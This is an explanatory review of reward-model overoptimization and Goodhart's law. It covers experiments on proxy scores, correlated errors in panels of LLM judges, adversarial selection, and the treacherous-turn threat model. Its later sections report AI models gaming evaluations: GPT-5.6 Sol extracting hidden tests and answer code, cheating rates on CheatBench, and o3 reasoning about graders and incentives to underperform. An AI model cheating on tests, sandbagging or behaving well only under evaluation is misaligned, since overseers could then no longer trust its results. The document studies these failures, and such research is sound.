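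Coste and colleagues report that their ensemble method practically eliminates overoptimization in best-of-n searches, while Eisenstein and colleagues report that ensembles only reduce it. The results probably differ because the two studies defined quality differently. Coste and colleagues defined it by a large reward model's scores, so any bias in that model, such as higher scores for long answers, counted as quality. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons and examined the resulting texts, where such a bias is visible.

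### How many judges is a panel worth?

Several studies from 2026 estimate r for panels of language models that act as judges. The correlations are between the judges' mistakes.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

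In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set. About half of these unanimous mistakes came from the judges overusing one label, "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of the items.

The studies disagree on whether mixing model families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested the preregistered hypothesis that judges from the same family or with the same prompt style would share more errors, but neither factor explained the shared errors well. One of its data sets did show a clear family effect, but even there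 the ten judges were worth only about 3.4 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Choosing judges from different families is probably still better, but the gain is limited. Even if every judge in the *SynthAVE* panel had come from a different family, a correlation of 0.34 would have capped the panel at the equivalent of about three independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a low equivalent number is not a reason to return to a single judge.

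These correlations come from ordinary items that nobody had selected for high scores. A search favors answers that fool every judge at once, and an average correlation doesn't determine how common those are. If each wrong answer independently had a 1 in 20 chance of fooling the whole panel, a search through 32 wrong answers would find at least one that did about 80 percent of the time.

### What a search can gain from shared error

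Afrin and Shihab bound the effect of a panel's errors on a best-of-n search. Let s² be the variance of the panel's average error, and assume that this error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the same variance. On average, the winner's score then exceeds its true quality by at most √(2s² ln n), and its quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. The first bound excludes any constant that the panel adds to the scores of all answers to a question, which can't change which answer wins.

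The proof uses only the largest and smallest errors among the candidates, so it holds however the errors are related to the goal. This generality makes the bound loose. In the example with ten scouts and a thousand players, the bound allows a shortfall of 4.5 points, but the actual shortfall is about 0.5.

Their test on real judges was small, with five judges, a set of mathematics problems and up to 32 answers per problem from a weak language model. Only 3 percent of the answers were correct, and 41 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates. Panels of five chose slightly better answers than single judges and inflated the winner's score much less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose clearly better answers than the plain average. The researchers also tried to certify a limit on the error from 80 pairs of answers, but the result was too wide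 to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

The bound also covers adaptive search, where each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, but only if the same limits on the errors hold after every step. A system that learns from the panel's scores may learn to produce answers that all the judges overrate, which breaks this condition. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover training that breaks it.

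## What have controlled experiments shown?

Researchers can't tell from ordinary data whether a proxy's errors depend on the goal at very high scores. To find out, they need a setting where they can score the goal itself for every answer, including the most unusual ones. Gao and colleagues built such a setting for reward models in 2022, and many later experiments copy it.

### A large reward model in place of people

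Paying people to judge thousands of optimized answers would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the goal V. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and kept 10% of the comparisons for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the large model's choices. In each experiment, the proxy U was the score from one of the smaller models. The answers came from language models of the GPT-3 family, responding to a broad mix of written instructions.

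The large model always chose the answer it scored higher, so its labels, unlike the choices of human judges, contained no randomness. The error X is therefore whatever the smaller model failed to learn, and it is fixed for each answer. Here "noise" can only mean that the errors show no pattern across many answers.

The researchers shifted all the scores so that the system's average before optimization was zero. Then they optimized the proxy with best-of-n, using n up to 60,000, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system in many small steps so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the goal rose at first and later fell. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same shape as typical of training runs, in which the training score keeps climbing while later evaluations peak and decline.

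Results for single questions are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, with a V of 0.48. With a hundred candidates, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, and U rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while V fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

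Most people would prefer the sponge, so the large model is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgment. The experiment measures only the gap between the small model and the large one. Gao and colleagues write that the other gap, between the labels and what people really want, plausibly contains most of the difficulty.

### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original one. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average goal:

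- Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. For best-of-n, α is the curve's initial slope and β measures how strongly it bends downwards.

Independent normal error would give a nearly straight line. In the earlier example where ability and error each have variance 1, the winner's ability is between 0.92 and 0.96 times d for every n from ten to a million, so α is a little over 0.9 and β is about zero. A clearly positive β therefore measures a departure from the simplest regressional case.

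The next table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show what the best-of-n formula implies.

| Candidates (n) | d | Average goal V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 100 billion | 4.9 | 0.07 |

The goal peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the baseline at d = α/β, which takes four times as much KL divergence. With these constants, an experimenter who stopped at a thousand candidates would see a plateau and no decline. Coste and colleagues, who reproduced the curves with open models, had trouble seeing the decline in best-of-n with the number of candidates they could feasibly sample. They made it visible by corrupting a quarter of the training labels.

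Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula still fitted when they extended the search to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10, which is better evidence for it than if they had chosen it after seeing all the data. They are less sure of their formula for reinforcement learning because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

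Several other results bear on how the two constants behave:

- Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size.
- Proxies that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Showing a proxy the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, while 8,000 different comparisons helped a good deal.
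- A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its goal peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between score and goal was almost the same. They tried only these two sizes.
- Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods.

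Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score but not the goal score. Its effect on the goal score was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Which effect bends the curve?

Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's classification to explain the parts of the curve. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and the goal's initial slope, α, to the regressional effect, because independent error accounts for a constant share of every gain in the proxy. They expect β to come mostly from the extremal effect. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is better, and the search then finds answers so long that extra length no longer adds quality.

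They expect causal failures to look like regressional ones here. For example, informative answers may be both long and good, so selecting for length may yield longer answers that are no better. They expect no adversarial effect, because the models of 2022 weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They advise caution about extrapolating the curves to systems that are powerful enough, which matters more now that some systems game their tests.

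Gao and colleagues argue for the extremal effect by elimination. Normal or very small independent error can't make the goal fall, and the goal did fall, so either the error has some other distribution or another effect is at work. They chose the second explanation, but their data don't exclude the first, since heavy-tailed independent error also makes the goal rise and then fall. When they presented the paper online, one reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. An author replied that at least one part of the regressional effect, the noise that meets the assumptions of their proof, can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

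Independent error cannot make a best-of-n search end below the baseline, so a search that ended there would show that the error was not independent. The fitted formula does eventually fall below the baseline, and Gao and colleagues write that its β term leads to an unbounded loss in the limit, but that limit is an extrapolation. According to the formula, a search with n = 60,000 ends below the baseline only if the score on the goal had already peaked by about n = 32.

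The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a testable prediction. Suppose developers divide the optimization into k rounds and train a fresh reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score on the true goal is higher by βd log k. The α term doesn't change, so retraining should reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional loss. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round helps less than the one before.

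Later work fits this loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining slows overoptimization, but by less each round. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a small reward model to match a more expensive one. When the small model learned only from numerical scores, the system overoptimized it within 200 training steps in every round. The small model resisted overoptimization better when it also learned from the expensive model's written feedback.

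### Are the errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested the heavy-tailed explanation by measuring the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a better-known one with 7 billion, Starling 7B-alpha. They used three kinds of text:

1. The first was 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.
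2. The second was 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat, a language model, scored by Starling. These scores also looked roughly normal. The Hill estimator, which estimates the thickness of a tail from the largest values in a sample, should settle on a stable number if the tail is heavy, and it didn't.
3. For the third, they searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using a method that other researchers had developed to break language models' safety training.

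The search found no sequence that would raise the average score much at a low KL divergence from Llama. The best sequence scored about 2.2, but Llama would produce it with a probability of roughly e^(−1340). A system that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million candidates reaches the same divergence and raises the average score far more. Catastrophic Goodhart requires scores that are very high relative to their rarity, and this sequence had a low score and was extremely rare.

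Because the tails looked light, Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to error that depends on the goal.

This reasoning holds for the best possible system under a KL penalty. As the penalty weakens, independent light-tailed error can never lower the average goal, which rises at a rate equal to the goal's variance. In best-of-n selection, however, such error can lower the goal. Suppose a proxy scores 99 answers in 100 exactly and gives the other one a normal error with 100 times the goal's standard deviation, regardless of the answer's quality. The winner's goal then falls from about 1.5 at n = 10 to about zero at n = 1,000.

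Such a proxy would be easy to spot, because one score in a hundred would be wildly off, and Starling's scores on ordinary text look nothing like that. Harald Cramér proved that if two independent variables add up to an exactly normal one, both must be normal. So if a score is normal and the goal still falls as the search gets harder, goal and error can't be independent.

A weakness of this evidence is that nobody measured both the decline and the tails on the same model. Gao and colleagues saw the decline in OpenAI's private reward models, and Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of public ones. A sample of 16,000 texts is also too small to learn much about answers that occur once in a million, and the direct search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible token sequences.

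Coste and colleagues found the same decline with open models, which makes it hard to believe one of the alternatives that Kwa and colleagues mention, that only OpenAI's models had heavy-tailed errors. The reward models Coste and colleagues used came from Pythia, the same family as the smaller of the two that Kwa and colleagues measured. The comparison isn't exact, because the best-of-n decline was clear only with corrupted labels. Dependence is the more likely explanation, though no one has demonstrated it directly.

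### When the path reaches a wall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated small worlds in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, such as a grid it must cross to reach a corner. Instead of using language models or learned rewards, they drew a random reward as the goal and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward in different proportions. The worlds were small enough to compute the agent's best behaviour at each level of optimization pressure. In 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases, the agent's reward on the goal rose and then fell as the pressure increased.

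That percentage depends on the mix of worlds and rewards they chose, so it doesn't show how often real systems fail. The study is useful because each proxy was a fixed reward and the calculation averaged out all chance, so lucky errors can't explain the declines, which Karwowski and colleagues explain with geometry.

An agent's policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The agent's average proxy score, U, is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and so is its average goal score, V. The possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimizing the proxy means moving through this solid in the direction that raises U fastest. V rises too as long as this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises V fastest. But when the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, and V may fall in the new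 direction.

An example with two coordinates, x and y, shows this. Let V = y and U = x + y, so the error is X = x. The directions in which V and U increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Suppose the agent can only reach points where x + 2y is at most 6 and y is at least −1.

| Point (x, y) | Score U | Goal V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2), the wall | 4 | 2 | 2 |
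| (8, −1), the end | 7 | −1 | 8 |

Until the path reaches the wall, half of every gain in the score is error, just as with independent normal error of equal variance. Along the wall, each further point of score lowers the goal by a point, and the agent ends up worse off than at the start. The rule for the error, X = x, is the same throughout, but at the wall the agent can no longer raise both quantities at once, like the content recommender that had used up its users' attention.

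The same picture explains why declines become more common under stronger optimization. Each time the path turns, it gains less proxy score per step, so it points further from the proxy's direction and is more likely to lead away from the goal.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule for a team that believes the goal's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's. The team should stop when the gain in score per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in open space. In the example, with θ = 45, the gain in open space is 1.41, so the cutoff is 1. The gain along the wall is 0.45, so the team stops at the wall, with V at its peak.

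But the rule is cautious because it accounts for every goal within that angle. If the goal had been V = x, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, sliding along the wall would have raised it from 2 to 8. In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It also fails if the true angle is larger than the team believes.

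### Experiments with newer models

Since 2025, researchers have repeated these experiments with open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, different kinds of proxy and the usual KL penalties. Performance on the goal doesn't always rise and then fall. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish four possible shapes under selection: steady improvement, a rise and a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy may cause no decline, for example if it overrates every answer equally.

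*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) produces the rise and fall in a simulation by overrating a few bad options that rarely come up. As n grows, the score of the selected option keeps rising, but its true value peaks and then falls if the rare bad options are overrated enough. The setup is the same as in the earlier example of one player in a million, with errors that the experimenters planted.

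*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the decline with a different kind of proxy, a grader that checks answers against a list of criteria. The researchers trained a language model on medical questions and tested it on a harder set from another source. The proxy and goal scores rose together until about step 240, when the goal score peaked at 31 percent. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72 percent and the goal score had fallen to about 28 percent. With science questions, the goal score fell 22 points from its peak. The decline was largest on questions unlike those in training, as one would expect from the extremal effect.

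Direct preference optimization trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes similar declines with this method at high KL divergence, so the problem can occur without an explicit proxy.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the clearest harm. After reinforcement learning, a legal question-answering model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

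An average below the baseline rules out independent error if the optimization only favours higher scores. Training can also damage a system in ways unrelated to the score, so the inference is weaker here than for best-of-n. A simpler sign of dependence is that the correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed near zero during training. If a score doesn't respond to the goal, its error (the score minus the true reward) is necessarily lower for better answers. This proxy was poor from the start, so the case is weak evidence about how good proxies fail.

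In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) started with much better proxies. They trained reward models on the judgments of two larger reward models, whose average score served as the goal. As a check, they used a separate set of language models, which agreed with the goal on about 86 percent of pairs. The proxies and the models trained against them had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the goal score had levelled off at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. A looser penalty made the drop larger.

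Between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in the proxy had no matching gain in the goal. A share of that size proves little on its own, because independent normal error with the same variance as the goal would account for half of the gain. But if the goal and the error were jointly normal, the share would stay the same throughout optimization. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, the cumulative share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600, because the goal rose almost as much as the proxy early on and barely rose later.

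The systems learned, among other things, to use formatting such as headings and bullet points. For a Qwen system with a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35 percent of the added error by the end of training. Formatting added no error under best-of-n, which only chooses among the original system's answers, even at n = 256. Training a system can therefore lead to errors that selecting among its existing answers does not. More data for the proxy also reduced the share of the gain that was error. At n = 64, that share fell from 42 percent for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17 percent for those trained on 80,000.

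They also found a large error that did not grow with optimization. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the proxies gave agreeing and disagreeing replies about the same score, although agreeing replies scored much lower on the goal itself. Training did not make the systems agree more often. Optimization increased only the errors that came with higher proxy scores. For example, the Qwen proxy scored confident, specific detail above honest uncertainty.

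The plateau hid some of the damage. Wang and colleagues asked the systems 300 factual questions, of a kind rare in the training prompts, and about 300 questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Systems trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about the nonexistent things 97 to 100 percent of the time, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering, and usually explained how to look the answer up instead. One of them answered 35 percent of the factual questions correctly before training and 2 percent afterwards, while its average goal on ordinary prompts declined little or not at all.

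## When does a search for high scores become adversarial?

Nobody in the controlled experiments was trying to fool a reward model, and Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effect in theirs. But the systems Wang and colleagues trained still picked up the habits their proxies overrated, such as inventing specific details. A reader who saw only the answers might well suspect a deliberate trick.

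A search can find overrated answers because it looks for high scores. Another agent that knows the measure can make bad cases score well. The system being optimized can also work out how its evaluator scores it and act on that. All three can produce the same bad answer with the same high score, but they differ in what happens when the search gets stronger or the measure changes.

### Goodhart's curse

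Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the tendency of a search to find overrated cases without looking for them. The entry *Goodhart's Curse* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes it as a combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. An agent that neutrally maximizes the proxy U will tend to reach cases where U exceeds the goal V, because a large error X is one way for U to be large.

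The entry compares this to a genie who grants a wish through a loophole. The genie need not be evil or know what the person meant. It looks for very high values of U, which are unusually common where U is wrong.

Suppose we estimate the values of ten actions, with normally distributed errors. Five of the actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten. He is only comparing ten numbers, though an observer might think he is trying to lose money.

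One proposed repair is to have an AI treat its proxy U as an uncertain estimate of some target T, which it learns more about over time, and avoid actions whose value it is unsure of. Arbital objects that people also have to define T, so the search will find the cases where T exceeds V. In its example, the developers define T by what human brains want. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure of T, so it listens when people object. Once it scans a brain and concludes that people want heroin most of all, it is no longer uncertain and has no reason to listen. The mistake was in T from the start, but the AI's ignorance had kept it away from the cases where the mistake mattered.

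According to the entry, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. It does describe an asymmetry in the example of an AI that maximizes smiles. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but making as many smiles as possible would produce tiny smiling faces and no happiness. The four effects grew out of this discussion. Garrabrant had proposed three mechanisms behind the curse, beginning with regression to the mean, in *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, a post he later replaced with *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

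### An agent that selects before the team does

In Goodhart's curse, the team's choice of what to search for affects which candidates it finds, but not any candidate's ability or error. An agent that knows the measure can change the set of candidates.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with a small model of Campbell's law. The regulator selects for a proxy, U = V + X. The agent has its own goal, W, and sees the regulator's choice of proxy before it acts. It then selects cases by the product W·X.

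For example, suppose an academy trains basketball players and decides which of them to enter in the draft. W is the profit it would make on a drafted player, relative to its average, and V is still the player's ability. The academy has coached its players for years, so it knows X, the amount by which the team's score will overrate each one. The product W·X is high for players who are more profitable than average and whom the score overrates. It is also high for players who are less profitable than average and whom the score underrates, because both factors are then negative.

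The product looks like a useless guide to profit. If W and X are independent, then

Cov(W, W·X) = E[W²X] − E[W]·E[W·X] = E[X]·Var(W),

which is zero when the average error is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant state that W and W·X are uncorrelated for a normal X with any average μ, but the formula shows that this requires μ = 0.

Among players selected for high scores, the average error is positive, so the covariance becomes positive too. If V, X and W are independent and standard normal, the correlation between the academy's profit and the product W·X is zero across all players, 0.56 among the top half by score, 0.85 among the top tenth and 0.93 among the top 1 percent. The team's selection therefore makes a useless measure a good one for the academy.

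Suppose the academy acts on this by entering only players for whom W·X is positive. This removes half of its players but doesn't raise the average profit on the rest, because the academy keeps equal numbers of profitable and unprofitable players. The relationship between score and ability in the pool hasn't changed, so the team would find nothing wrong however many players it checked. But when the team drafts the top 1 percent, nearly all of those players have a positive error and are therefore profitable. The academy's average profit per drafted player rises from zero to about 0.8 standard deviations.

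The team hasn't lost anything yet, since the players it drafts are as good as before. Harming the team requires a further assumption. W and V might conflict, as Garrabrant assumes when he describes the two goals as competing for resources. Or the academy might select harder. If it enters only players whose W·X is at least 2, about 3 percent of them, the variance of the error rises from 1 to about 3.3, because large errors make large products more likely. The correlation between score and ability falls from 0.71 to 0.48, which the team would notice if it rechecked its scores on the new pool.

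### Bad players just above the threshold

An agent that knows the team's threshold can do more damage with less interference. Suppose a million candidates have ability and error that are independent and standard normal. The team announces that it will take everyone above some score. The academy then finds 100 players with an ability of −2 and inflates their scores to just above the threshold.

| Ordinary players the team admits | Threshold | Average ability without the academy | Average ability with its 100 players |
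|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.38 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.3 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.0 | 3.17 | −1.53 |

The academy has changed only one candidate in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 candidates would include none of the academy's players nine times out of ten, and a sample taken before the announcement would show no sign of them. This calculation supports Garrabrant's remark about tampering with a few extreme cases.

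In the earlier example of one player in a million, the rare player scored 10 whatever the team did, so a team that knew about him could have set a limit below 10. Here the bad players' scores rise with the threshold, so raising it removes only honest candidates. In the last row of the table, ten honest players remain, along with all hundred from the academy.

The academy's knowledge of the threshold matters as much as its ability to inflate scores. If it had guessed a threshold of 4.4 and the team had secretly used 5.3, its effort would have been wasted. If it had guessed too high, its plan would still have worked, but it would have had to inflate each player's score more than necessary.

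### Adversaries work through the other effects

The academy uses mechanisms that can also arise without an adversary, and Manheim and Garrabrant understand the adversarial effect in this way. Filling the pool with players who have large errors worsens the regressional effect. Creating a group of players who are bad only at high scores produces an extremal effect. The academy could also exaggerate its players' heights, which would change the measure without changing anyone's ability, as in the causal effect.

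They separate these cases from cobra effects, in which the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The offer changes the agent's goal from W to W + U, because the agent now gains from a high score. In what they call a normal cobra effect, the agent finds another cause of the score that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant. For example, a government that pays for dead cobras may have assumed that the number of live ones depends only on nature, and so ignored that people can breed them.

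Arbital gives a less doubtful example from IBM, which once paid its programmers for each line of code. The number of lines then became an even worse measure of productivity than before.

A cobra effect can also occur when the agent only selects among existing options without changing them. Suppose the team pays its scouts a bonus for every inch of a recruit's height. The scouts don't alter anyone's height, but they search much harder among very tall people than the team would have, so they find more people with pituitary disorders. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect. The scouts aren't trying to deceive the team, and they may not know that extra height eventually stops being useful.

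### Is "adversarial" a single category?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes two objections its author originally had to the adversarial category. It seemed too broad to be useful, and it was defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically. This mismatch makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap, or that together they cover everything.

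The author partly withdrew both objections. Goodhart's law has so many sides that a mixed set of definitions may be the best anyone can do, and the adversarial category is worth keeping but needs subdividing. One suggested division separates incentives whose best outcome is the wrong one from incentives that go wrong only locally. An example of the second kind is a tax of 10 percent on incomes up to $100,000 and 15 percent on the whole of any higher income. Someone who earns $100,000 keeps $90,000, while someone who earns $101,000 keeps $85,850 and would have to earn about $105,900 to keep $90,000.

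The same post describes a program learning to move around a room. It often lost points, rarely gained any, and could end an attempt without penalty by leaving the room, so it learned to leave at once. The post groups this with the tax example, but a taxpayer who turns down extra work understands the rule, whereas the program only ended up with the behaviour that scored best. The room example belongs with Goodhart's curse, so the complaint about breadth is partly justified.

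Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial effect as less clear than the others. He had tried to clarify it in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which classifies the failures that arise when several agents optimize at once. He said its main point is that every such failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Some involve no adversary, such as the overuse of a shared resource. He added that the paper had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped.

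The adversarial effect can be defined statistically as one in which the errors change in response to the selection rule, as they did for the academy's players when the team raised the threshold. In the regressional and extremal effects, every case has a fixed ability and a fixed error before anyone selects.

This definition doesn't require an agent, however. Barnyard grass in rice fields has come to resemble rice because farmers who weeded by eye pulled out the plants that looked different. The weeds adapted to the farmers' rule without understanding it. Similarly, if an AI system trained on a score adapts to that score, this doesn't prove that the system understands it.

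### A system that understands its evaluator

Garrabrant calls the adversarial effect the mechanism behind a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, V is always doing what people want, U is doing so during training, when the AI is too weak to take over, and W is whatever the AI wants to do with the universe.

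A system that pursues W and understands its situation would get a perfect score in training, and so would a system that really shares V. No amount of selection on U can distinguish the two, because the error is zero in every case the developers can test and appears only afterwards. This argument concerns what could happen with a sufficiently capable system. The evidence from current systems concerns the more modest question of whether they take their evaluators into account at all.

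Reports of test-gaming often don't establish whether the search was adversarial. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term covers both a student who copies homework, knowing how the teacher will mark it, and the program that left the room.

A change in the evaluator would distinguish the student's strategy from a learned habit. If the teacher started to mark handwriting, the student would adapt as soon as he heard about it, while a learned habit would continue until further training removed it.

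### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a nonprofit that estimates the length of task an AI model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In June 2026, it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

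| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model for something other than doing the task. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, though any cheating that METR missed would inflate the figure. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

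According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. The score was therefore least reliable at the top of the range, where the model's best results would be. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

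Sol's tricks alone don't show that it understood its evaluator. Training on programming tasks with hidden tests could reward any habit that happens to reveal the tests, and the model could then repeat the habit without considering who wrote them. METR found stronger evidence in Sol's raw reasoning, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, which would mean the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

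People can adapt to this test too. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, and that many of them were cybersecurity contests or machine learning projects. A developer could train a model on more tasks like these, and one or two extra successes would raise its time horizon considerably. The post doesn't accuse the laboratories of doing this to raise their scores, since they have other reasons to want those skills, but the effect on the score would be the same whatever the motive.

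Cheating is also common outside METR's tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced in 2026. The probability of cheating was 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75 percent or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored the benchmark, believes that models know when someone is monitoring them. The rates alone can't establish that, because a model that habitually takes shortcuts would score just as badly.

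### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write before they answer, looking for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. During a part of o3's training that came before any safety training, the share of samples in alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no tasks of that type. Metagaming in general also increased in tests of ability.

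Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify records, reasoning about oversight grew while the total length stayed about the same. In another, the researchers told the model either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased much more when a high score would block deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. A fixed habit of mentioning tests wouldn't depend on the incentive.

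The model didn't behave better as it reasoned more about graders. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high, although successful exploitation of the training tasks remained very rare. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model misjudged what the test measured in about 70 percent of the samples where it tried to game it. Selection for high scores wouldn't directly favour a strategy that doesn't work, so these failures suggest that the model was acting on a mistaken belief about the evaluator.

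### Changing what a model believes

A model's written reasoning doesn't always match its behavior, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed the beliefs directly. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks.

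The researchers call the difference in behaviour the grader gap. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second copy 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. Since both copies read about both styles, familiarity with one style can't explain a large gap.

Across successive versions of a model from o3's training, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The later version's honesty also depended much more on what its documents had said graders reward. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish the job, and whether it kept the promise varied with what it believed about the grader.

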